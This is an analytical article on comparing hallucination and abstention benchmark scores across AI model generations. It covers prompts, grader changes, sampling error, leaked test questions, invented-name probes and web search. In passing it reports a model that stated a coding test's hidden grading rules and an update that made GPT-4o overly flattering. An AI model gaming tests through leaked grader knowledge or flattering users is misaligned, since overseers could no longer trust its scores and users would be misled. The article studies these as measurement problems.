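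Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 percent of the questions under the second prompt, so the team left it out of the analysis. For the other four models, including GPT-4o, confidence under the first prompt predicted which questions they skipped under the second. They behaved roughly as if they abstained whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. They also adjusted their abstentions when the team specified a threshold.

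A prompt can change a model's confidence threshold for answering without changing its knowledge. The effect depends on how many of the model's answers fall between the old and new thresholds. Suppose a new prompt raises the threshold from 50 to 70 percent, and 60 percent of the answers in that range were right. A model with 200 answers in the range would now abstain on all of them, losing 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones. A model with 30 would lose 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

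The same wording can even push models in different directions. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence and a claim, varying who made the claim and how. When the evidence was neutral and a confident earlier reply from the assistant made the claim, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often than with no claim. When an insistent user made it, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, but Gemma's rate barely changed. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the increase may partly reflect that request. Nvidia's Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

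Even when the prompt stays the same, newer models may score better only because they follow it better. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three OpenAI models with an instruction to abstain when they had no supporting evidence. On 100 questions without any evidence, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 62 times, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time. The test counted any answer to these questions as a hallucination, even a correct one, so the hallucination rate fell from 38 percent to zero. This shows that the newer models followed the instruction, but not that they knew more or had a better sense of what they knew. In another part of the study, the same instruction made both newer models abstain on 10 percent of the questions they could have answered from the evidence.

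Some abstentions may not express uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) replaced the option "Unknown" in multiple-choice and true-or-false questions with random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", and the abstention rate changed by 2.5 points on average and never by more than 6.2. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for free-form answers, so this effect doesn't apply to them, but it is a reason not to treat every abstention as an admission of ignorance.

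Prompts also differ greatly in how strongly they discourage wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience prompt only tells a model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. One prompt in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) claims that the person asking will be fined and imprisoned if the model makes mistakes. Scores from prompts this different don't belong in the same trend.

Comparing models at the same answer rate is one way to separate their ability from their willingness to answer. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy, and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05 percent of all questions and the second to 8 percent. But the second might also be 99 percent accurate if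 it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. To find out, a tester would rank each model's answers by confidence, keep the same number of top-ranked answers from each, and compare the errors. This requires a confidence score for every answer, which leaderboards don't normally publish.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model trained to abstain kept nearly the same answer rate when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. They note that such models' answer rates are also hard to change with prompts. A revised prompt could therefore greatly change the scores of an older generation that guesses freely but barely change those of a newer one that learned in training when to abstain.

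### One model name, several entries

Leaderboards often list a model several times, once for each level of reasoning effort, and the choice of entry can reverse a trend. In the August 2025 table on its original articles, Vectara gave GPT-4.1 a hallucination rate of 2.0 percent and GPT-5 a rate of 1.4 percent at high effort and 4.9 percent at minimal effort. Someone comparing the two models could report either a small improvement or a rate that more than doubled.

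More reasoning effort doesn't always lower the hallucination rate. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 6.8 percent at low effort, 4.6 percent with no effort level specified, and 5.1 percent at high effort. The two lower rates amount to about 38 and 42 flagged summaries out of 831, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max, Xhigh and High settings, with accuracies of 79, 78 and 77 percent. Subtracting the net scores of 67, 65 and 64 from these accuracies gives wrong-answer shares of about 12, 13 and 13 percent, so extra effort here mainly increases the number of right answers. In Jackson and colleagues' launch results, GPT-5 at minimal effort was among the ten most accurate models but had a high hallucination rate.

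Comparing the best entry from each generation favors the generation with more entries. If a new model has five equally good entries, and chance shifts each score independently by about one point, the best of the five will score about 1.2 points above their true level on average, while a predecessor with one entry gets no such boost. The new model may also have an effort level that its predecessor lacked, in which case the comparison partly measures how much computation each model was allowed to use.

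The best entry can also depend on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on net score at its highest setting, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate at medium effort. A trend line that takes the highest net score and the lowest hallucination rate from each generation may combine results that no single setting achieved.

Comparing entries with the same label, such as "high", helps but isn't enough, because the label may mean far more computation in one generation than in the next. Artificial Analysis also publishes each entry's token count and cost per task. Comparing generations that used similar numbers of tokens is fairer than comparing those that only share a label. Someone deciding whether to upgrade, though, may reasonably compare the settings they would use.

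Artificial Analysis also limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models get the maximum their developers allow. A model that reached its limit before answering would return an empty reply, which the AA-Omniscience grader is instructed to count as not attempted.

### Replacing the grader

Three models have graded AA-Omniscience since its launch. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. The grader later changed to Gemini 3 Flash, and on August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that with GPT-5.6 Luna, citing strong agreement with human judgment.

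Most models moved by less than a point on the composite index after the August update, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. These changes are weak evidence of how AA-Omniscience scores moved, because the same update also replaced the graders of two other tests and revised a fourth test. The hallucination rate also currently makes up only 5 percent of the index, so a 10-point rise in a model's rate would lower its index by only half a point.

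Between June and late August, Claude Fable 5's accuracy rose by about four points and its hallucination rate by almost nine. One possible explanation is that the new grader marked correct about four replies per 100 that the old one had marked partial or not attempted. With the index's current weights, the higher accuracy would add about 0.4 points and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.4, leaving the index almost unchanged.

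The instructions in Jackson and colleagues' paper leave room for graders to disagree. They require a number to be correct to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 meters for a height of 1.73. They also mark "1.5" incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 because the answer is "correct but incomplete", which sounds much like the paper's definition of a partial answer.

Whether a grader calls such a reply incorrect or partial doesn't affect accuracy, but it can change the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong. If a new grader changed one of those 12 from incorrect to partial, the net score would rise by one point and the hallucination rate would fall by almost five points, from 12/21 to 11/21.

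Graders disagree more on some tasks than on others. SimpleQA's grader almost always agreed with OpenAI's researchers, but the strictest of the three FaithJudge judges counted more than twice as many hallucinations as the most lenient.

A grader may also favor models from its own developer. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges on AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, but it uses only one grader on AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience has reference answers, which limit the effect of this bias, and there is no evidence that Luna favors OpenAI's models. But the August switch replaced a Google grader with an OpenAI one, so a small change in the gap between the two developers' scores at that date would be hard to interpret.

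Artificial Analysis says that all its published results now reflect the August changes. Scores taken from the live page on the same day should therefore come from the same grader, even for models released months apart. Scores saved in June and September come from different graders.

### Linking scores across a version break

When a leaderboard changes its questions, readers can use models tested on both versions to link the old and new scores. Vectara ran many older models on its new articles in November 2025 but left out those it believed were no longer widely used.

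The table shows five models with rates on both sets. The old rates come from Vectara's August 2025 table. The new rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and gpt-oss-120b come from Vectara's relaunch announcement. The other three new rates are secondhand, from a website that collects benchmark results.

| Model | Old articles (%) | New articles (%) | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
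| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | above 10 | more than 4 |

No single multiplier converts the old rates into the new ones. A multiplier of 2.8, estimated from the figures for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, would predict a rate of about 8 percent for Flash-Lite, more than twice its actual rate.

A more complicated formula based only on the old rate wouldn't work either, because it would have to give similar new rates to models with similar old ones. Flash-Lite and gpt-oss-120b had about 24 and 20 flagged summaries out of 831 on the old articles, but Flash-Lite's new rate is 3.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b's is above 10 percent. The new articles and prompt seem to test abilities that the old ones didn't, and models differ in those abilities.

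Model names can also be ambiguous. Vectara's old table has separate entries for DeepSeek-V3 at 3.9 percent and its March 2025 update, DeepSeek-V3-0324, at 8.0 percent. If the rate of 6.1 percent on the new set belongs to the update, that model's rate fell from 8.0 percent instead of rising from 3.9 percent. A pair of scores is useful only if both come from the same release and setting.

The safest approach is to compare both generations on the new set, without converting anything. The next table does this for three developers. CodingFleet copied the later models' rates from Vectara's board in May 2026.

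| Earlier and later model | Earlier on old articles, later on new (%) | Both on new articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.2 → 12.0 | 11.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 2.0 → 9.3 | 5.6 → 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.9 → 8.6 | 6.1 → 8.6 |

Mixing the two sets makes Claude's hallucination rate appear to almost triple. On the new articles alone, it hardly changed. The rates for the other two developers still rose, but only about half as much as in the mixed comparison. These comparisons hold only if Vectara didn't change its detector between November and May.

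If the earlier model has no score on the new set, a third model with scores on both sets can sometimes help. Suppose model B did better than model A on the old set, and model C did better than B on the new one. That is some evidence that C is better than A, but the two gains can't be added because they are on different scales. Even whether C is better than A is uncertain, since A might have done better than B on the new set.

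For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of net scores on versions 1 and 1.1 for models tested on both. Scoring every model only on the questions both versions share would make the versions even easier to compare, and the company could do this from stored replies without running retired models again.

Scores can stay nearly the same when the question set changes. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and the average scores differed by 0.2 points. Scores tend to shift when an operator changes the kind of question it selects, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed the saturated questions.

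### Sampling error

Even if nothing about a test changes, its score depends on which questions happen to be in it. For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that gets half of 1,000 questions right, the margin is about 3 points in either direction. The next table applies the formula to other scores.

| Score | Rate (%) | Questions or summaries counted | Margin (points) |
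|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified | 50 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1's rate on Vectara's old articles | 2 | 831 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7's rate on Vectara's new articles | 12 | about 7,700 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience | 79 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | about 57 | about 630 | 3.9 |

Fable 5.2's two AA-Omniscience figures come from the same run, but the hallucination rate has a much wider margin because it counts only the roughly 630 questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.1 missed almost 2,000 questions on the older, larger set, so its hallucination rate had a margin of about 2 points. A future model with 90 percent accuracy on the current set would miss only 300, and the margin could reach nearly 6 points.

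If two models' results are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone. When each model gets about half of 1,000 questions right, the margin for the difference is about 4.4 points. But models tested on the same questions tend to miss the same ones, which makes the true margin smaller.

Suppose two generations get the same result on 900 of 1,000 questions. On the other 100, only the newer model is right on 70 and only the older one on 30, so the newer model is 4 points more accurate. The margin calculated from those 100 questions is about 1.9 points, so the gain is probably real, even though the 4.4-point margin would not rule out chance. Readers can do this calculation only if the leaderboard publishes results for each question.

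Repeat runs measure only how much a model's score varies by chance on the same questions. In Jackson and colleagues' repeat runs, the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. This is presumably on the scale before they multiply by 100, which would make it less than half a point. The same model will therefore get nearly the same score on the same questions, but its score could vary more on a new set, even one that the same team chose in the same way.

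## Leaked questions and invented names that become known

Even if a leaderboard's questions, prompt and grader stay the same, a later model may have been trained on the questions or their answers, which is called contamination. When a leaked question is about a real fact, the model learns the true answer and its accuracy rises. When the question is about an invented person or thing, the model can learn either that the name is fake or that it is real, so its score can rise or fall.

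### Leaked questions about real facts

The invented model from earlier got 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 35 wrong, and abstained on 20. Suppose its successor is identical, except that its training data included the answers to 12 of the 60 questions the first model didn't get right. If those 12 are a representative mix, they replace 7 wrong answers, 4 abstentions and 1 partial answer. Accuracy rises from 40 to 52 percent and the net score from 5 to 24. The hallucination rate stays at 58 percent, because the successor gives wrong answers to 28 of the 48 questions it doesn't get right. It is no better at abstaining when it can't answer correctly, and it would score the same as its predecessor on 100 new questions.

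The successor has learned 12 more facts, but a test is useful because its questions represent a much larger body of facts. A model that learned only the facts on the test therefore gets a score that overstates its knowledge.

SimpleQA's answers are easy to find online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports that search agents came across copies of the dataset on Hugging Face. Programs that collect training data could find them too. But a correct answer is weak evidence that a particular model learned from such a copy, since most SimpleQA questions draw on Wikipedia, which developers generally train on anyway.

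A model that writes out the test questions gives much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had only the first, broad stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

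Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of math problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. On TriviaQA, the test in the study most similar to SimpleQA, no model reproduced more than 0.3 percent of the items.

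The TriviaQA result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not test SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience. Their matching rule also misses models that learned an answer but cannot recite the question, and models that saw the question reworded. Reworded questions can get past the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites a 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test items. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that even a relatively small amount of leaked material can inflate scores.

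The concern is more direct for TruthfulQA, an older set of questions about common misconceptions. *HalluLens* attributes the high scores on it to the test now being in developers' training data.

Leakage can also begin between one model generation and the next. *Benchleaking* repeated an earlier study of Moonshot's Kimi models on a coding test whose grading rules are hidden from the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. If the same happened on a factual test, the newer model would appear to have gained knowledge.

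### Comparing public and private questions

An operator can limit the damage from leaks by keeping most questions private. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. A model with Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 would have reached only about 14 by memorizing all 600. The best score on that version rose to 44, so leaked public questions can't explain most of the improvement.

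For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public questions with their scores on the private ones. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. If many of the models had trained on the public questions, their public scores should have been higher.

A reader could not detect widespread leakage from the correlation alone. If every model gained 10 points on the public questions, the correlation would stay at 0.991, and only the average difference would change. Leakage in a single model would barely affect that average. If one of the 86 models gained 17 points, the average difference would move by only 0.2 points, so a reader would have to compare that model's two scores to notice the gain.

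Artificial Analysis made the comparison at the launch of version 1.1, when models had had little opportunity to train on the new public set. The result therefore mainly shows that the public and private questions were about equally hard at launch. That makes it a good baseline for checking later models, whose developers will have had time to collect the public questions.

Close agreement at launch may also reflect how Artificial Analysis chose the questions. For version 1, Jackson and colleagues deliberately picked a public set on which models scored about the same as on the full set. If the company did this again, a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

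Some leakage would raise both the public and private scores and leave no gap between them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on some items in a test can improve a model's results on the others. A model trained on the public AA-Omniscience questions might therefore do better on the private ones too. The private questions are also not completely secret, because Artificial Analysis has to send them, without the answers, to developers' servers to test commercial models.

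### Questions about things that don't exist

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of questions about real facts, and Vectara supplies an article to summarize. None of them directly tests whether a model makes up information about something that doesn't exist.

An invented-name probe is a question about a person, work or thing that does not exist. The right response is to say that it doesn't exist or to abstain. Because there is no true answer to misremember, a detailed description is much clearer evidence of fabrication than a wrong answer about a real fact, though a model may still mistake the invented name for a similar real one.

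*HalluLens*, by researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, creates new names each time someone runs the test. One of its two methods mixes parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. The software checks each result against the database that supplied the real names. The team made 2,000 names in each of the four categories.

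For the second method, language models generate names for fictional businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models can often identify names they generated themselves, so two models generate names and a third combines them. The team looks up each name with Brave Search and keeps only those that don't appear in the results. Each of three rounds produced 650 names.

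The model under test receives a request about an invented thing in one of ten phrasings, such as "Can you describe" followed by its name. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then classifies whether the reply treats the thing as real. Its classifications agreed with human ones about 95 percent of the time. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that treat an invented thing as real.

Neither check proves that a name is unused. A species may be missing from the database, and a small shop may have no web page. Other researchers use different checks:

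- *PhantomBench* (2026) removes any name that appears in a very large collection of web text, which is closer to what models train on.
- *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the letter patterns of real ones. It screens places against the GeoNames database and drugs and diseases against biomedical databases, then adds web searches.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) acknowledges that contamination may have skewed its results, even though the team checked that its invented names were rare in training data. In a large set, a few names that turn out to be real have little effect. If they made up 1 percent of the set, they could change the false acceptance rate by at most about one point.

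### What HalluLens found

*HalluLens* also includes a test with newly written questions about real facts from Wikipedia. Comparing the two tests helps distinguish a model that recognizes invented names from one that refuses most questions. The table shows seven of the 13 models, all from 2024.

| Model | Real questions refused (%) | Real questions answered correctly (%) | False acceptance of invented names (%) |
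|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 30.1 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 42.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 24.2 | 83.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B. It answered about 10 more real questions per 100 correctly, but its wrong answers to real questions also rose, from about 18 to 40 per 100, and it accepted invented names far more often. Accuracy alone would show only the improvement, not the increase in fabrication that the invented names reveal.

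The newer Llama answered more readily in general, which probably explains much of the change. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, had a low false acceptance rate but also refused 83 percent of the questions about real facts, so it may not have been especially good at spotting fakes.

How readily a model answers questions only partly explains how often it accepts invented names. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B refused real questions equally often, yet Claude accepted invented names more than five times as often as Llama. GPT-4o had the most knowledge of real subjects and still accepted 42 percent of the invented names.

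Acceptance rates also depend on the type of name. All 13 models accepted the mixed scientific and medical names more often than the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o's rates were 66 and 19 percent, respectively. The averages in the table weight the two types equally, and a different weighting would change them. Google's Gemma models were credited with recognizing invented medicines because they refused every question about them, but a safety rule makes them refuse questions about real medicines too.

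The judge's yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show differences between replies. Claude sometimes gave a sentence or two about an invented plant and then said it couldn't confidently add more, which would count the same as a long, confident description.

### How an invented name becomes known

An invented name works as a probe only while models have no information about it. Later models may learn from news articles about a test that its names are fake. Other pages may repeat the names without explaining where they came from, which makes the names look real.

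Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 invented names, and 30 of the 100 later become known. Its successor handles unfamiliar names exactly as before and accepts 28 of the other 70. If the successor's training data describes the 30 known names as fake, it rejects them all, and the false acceptance rate falls from 40 percent to 28 percent. If the data presents them as real, it accepts them all, and the rate rises to 58 percent.

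Bixonimania is a well-documented example of an invented name that spread. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up this eye condition to show how false information gets into language models. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two papers about it in early 2024. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Yet in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

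A medical journal then published a peer-reviewed article that cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She believes this made the condition look more credible to language models. The journal, Cureus, withdrew the article in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The article's authors disagreed with the decision.

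The chatbots' replies don't prove that the models had learned about bixonimania in training. Copilot could search the web and replied within weeks of the first posts, so it may have found them that way. But later models could have learned from the pages while they were online. Since then, news coverage and a Wikipedia page have explained that the condition is fake.

The same question about bixonimania would therefore test different things in different model generations, even without search. The name couldn't have been in the training data of a model trained before 2024, so any description would be made up. A model trained in 2025 might repeat claims from the fake papers. That would not be a hallucination under *HalluLens*'s definition, because the reply would agree with the training data. A model trained in late 2026 might call the condition a hoax because its training data included reports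 of the experiment.

Some researchers take their invented names from existing datasets, which carries the same risk. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces real names in factual questions with names from a published set of questions about fictional worlds. A later model's training data may include that set. The examples printed in the *HalluLens* paper, including Storyhouse, are also poor choices for a new test.

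### A test on one real person

A test can also use a real person about whom models have little information. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for a biography of himself and counted the false statements. He is a software researcher who isn't widely known, and he can check details about his life that an outside grader might miss. He gave each model the same short prompt through its developer's or another company's API.

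GPT-4 made 7 errors, GPT-4o made 2, GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 made 2 and GPT-5.2 made none. Google's error count rose instead, from 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Among Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus 4 made 2 errors and Claude Opus 4.5 made none.

The test shows that specific models made false claims about a real person. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, falsely credited him with a research position at McGill University and a research group that doesn't exist. Other errors, such as dating his doctorate to 2007 instead of 2008, could be faulty recall.

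A test with one prompt about one person, Monperrus, can't show how often a model fabricates in general. The results table has a single count for each model, so a difference of two errors between generations could easily come from what the models knew about Monperrus or from the particular reply they produced. The number of errors also depends on how much a model writes. The longest biography was eight times the length of the shortest, and a short, vague reply has fewer chances to be wrong. Qwen3-235B avoided errors by replying that there was no widely recognized person of that name and giving no biography.

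The paper also makes the test less useful for future models. It lists the models' mistakes alongside correct details such as his birth year, university and doctoral supervisor. A later model could learn these facts from the paper and score better without becoming more cautious about other obscure people.

### Fresh names for each generation

No public leaderboard appears to test successive model generations on fresh invented names, although the tools to do so already exist. *HalluLens*'s code is public, and *PhantomBench* can generate new names for a chosen subject. *HalluLens* also found that model rankings were consistent across its three sets of invented businesses, events and products, so replacing the names need not make the results erratic.

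An operator could generate a new batch of invented names for each round and run both the new model and its predecessor on it. The comparison within each round would be fair even if one batch were harder than the last. Adding obscure but real names would expose models that refuse everything unfamiliar. With 2,000 invented names and a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, small enough to detect fairly modest changes.

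## Models with web search against models without it

Scores on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience normally come from calling the model directly through its API, without a consumer product's search, routing or hidden instructions. Most people use a product such as ChatGPT, where the same model can look things up. The product may give fewer false answers than the model alone, but it may also pick up falsehoods from search results and repeat them.

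### What a product adds to a model

Web search is the biggest addition. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many API requests don't use it, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model.

A product may also combine several models under one name. At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. People who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models. OpenAI kept training the router on user behavior, so the share of messages each model answered could change over time.

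The mix of fast and reasoning models affects how often the product is wrong. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT and with browsing on, 9.6 percent of the fast model's factual claims were wrong, compared with 4.5 percent of the reasoning model's. Without any change to either model, the product's error rate would be about 8.6 percent if the reasoning model made a fifth of all claims, and about 7 percent if it made half.

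Products also send the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in ChatGPT.

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5, labeled August 15 and October 3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while OpenAI's coding product, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. A test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could have measured either version.

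### From a memory test to a lookup test

A model without search has to recall the winner's name to answer SimpleQA's question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. A model with search has to write a suitable query, find the right page and copy the name, so a wrong answer usually means that the search went wrong.

In a February 2026 audit, researchers gave six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC news, which the models could not have seen in training. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in 39 percent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33 percent, it had used a different source on the same topic. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but one chatbot answered 10 percent after finding an English-language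 industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent. When chatbots found the right source, they almost always answered correctly.

SimpleQA suits search especially well, because each question asks for one fact that its writer found on a web page. This explains why DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 97.1 percent on it. DeepSeek lists the result under "Agentic Tool Use", separately from the results "w/o Tool Use". The same group includes BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, though the heading doesn't mention search specifically.

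This score is the highest in LLM Stats' *SimpleQA* table, where the average is 37.8 percent. The table lists each model's context length, price and license, but not whether it used tools. The site hasn't verified any of the developers' scores. The 59-point gap between DeepSeek's model and the average therefore can't be read as a gap in knowledge.

Mixing scores with and without tools can also create a false trend between generations. DeepSeek reported 30.1 percent for its earlier R1 model, without tools, so a chart that included both R1 and V3.2-Exp would show a rise of 67 points. A fairer comparison, from DeepSeek's own table, is with V3.1-Terminus, the immediate predecessor of V3.2-Exp, which scored 96.8 percent with tools, 0.3 points lower. That difference is about 13 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Roughly 3 percent of the questions are faulty, so neither model had much room to score higher.

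### The same models with browsing on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, with and without web search. Two of the three test sets, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, contain prompts for detailed replies about broad subjects or about particular people, places and things. The third, FActScore, contains prompts for biographies of notable people. A copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each reply, and other copies checked them on the web.

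The table shows the percentage of claims that were false, taken from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LongFact-Objects | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| FActScore | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

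Browsing lowered the rate of false claims in every case, most of all in o3's biographies. But GPT-5 without browsing still had a lower rate than o3 with browsing on all three tests, so search can't explain all of the improvement between generations.

The error rate for biographies falls from 24.2 percent for o3 through the API to 1.0 percent for GPT-5 in ChatGPT. How much of that drop is due to browsing and how much to the new model depends on which change is counted first. Turning on browsing for o3 removes 18.5 points, which leaves 4.7 for the change of model. Changing the model first removes 20.5 points and leaves 2.7 for browsing.

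The smallest differences in the table may be due to grading mistakes, because a few mistakes can change the rate considerably when only about 1 percent of claims are false. OpenAI compared a similar grader with human reviewers and found that they agreed on 75 percent of claims, although it judged that the grader was often right when they disagreed.

The improvement was much smaller on short questions. On SimpleQA without web access, accuracy was 54 percent for o3 and 55 percent for GPT-5, while wrong answers fell from 46 to 40 percent of all questions. A model writing a long reply can leave out details it isn't sure of, but answering a SimpleQA question requires one particular detail.

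GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o in a test of literature reviews, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. It still got 39 percent of its citations wrong.

Real conversations are harder than the public test sets. With browsing on, o3 got 12.7 percent of its claims wrong on the typical ChatGPT prompts, and GPT-5's reasoning model got 4.5 percent wrong. Both rates are well above the same models' rates on LongFact and FActScore with browsing. OpenAI published no results for these prompts with browsing off, so these rates don't show how much search contributed.

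### Memory and search on the FACTS Leaderboard

Google's FACTS suite scores the same models on memory and on search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that models answer without tools, and FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that they answer with web search. Every model searches through the Brave Search API, so no developer benefits from having a better search engine of its own.

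The next table compares successive models from three developers. The share of wrong answers is 100 percent minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: right (%) | Memory: wrong (%) | Search: right (%) | Search: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 |
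| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 62.4 | 24.6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 36.9 | 65.0 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 |

Gemini improved on both tests, and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both. GPT-5.1 also searched less, averaging 3.3 searches per question compared with 4.3 for GPT-5. Fewer searches alone don't explain its lower score, because Gemini 3 Pro had the best result with an average of 3.4.

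On the test without web search, Claude 4.5 Opus gave about 19 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude 4.1 Opus, mainly because it abstained half as often. On the test with search, it gave 8 more right answers and fewer than 2 more wrong ones. Someone who only used Claude with search would probably see the newer model as an improvement.

The two sets contain different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the effect of search. Cheng and colleagues kept a memory question only if Wikipedia contained the answer and five open-weight models had all failed to give it. Many of the search questions need several lookups. One type replaces a name with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse.

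The team did compare the two conditions directly on that type of question, which makes up almost half of the search set. Gemini models available at the time got 30 percent right without search and 38 percent with it. That 8-point gain is far smaller than the one search seems to give on SimpleQA.

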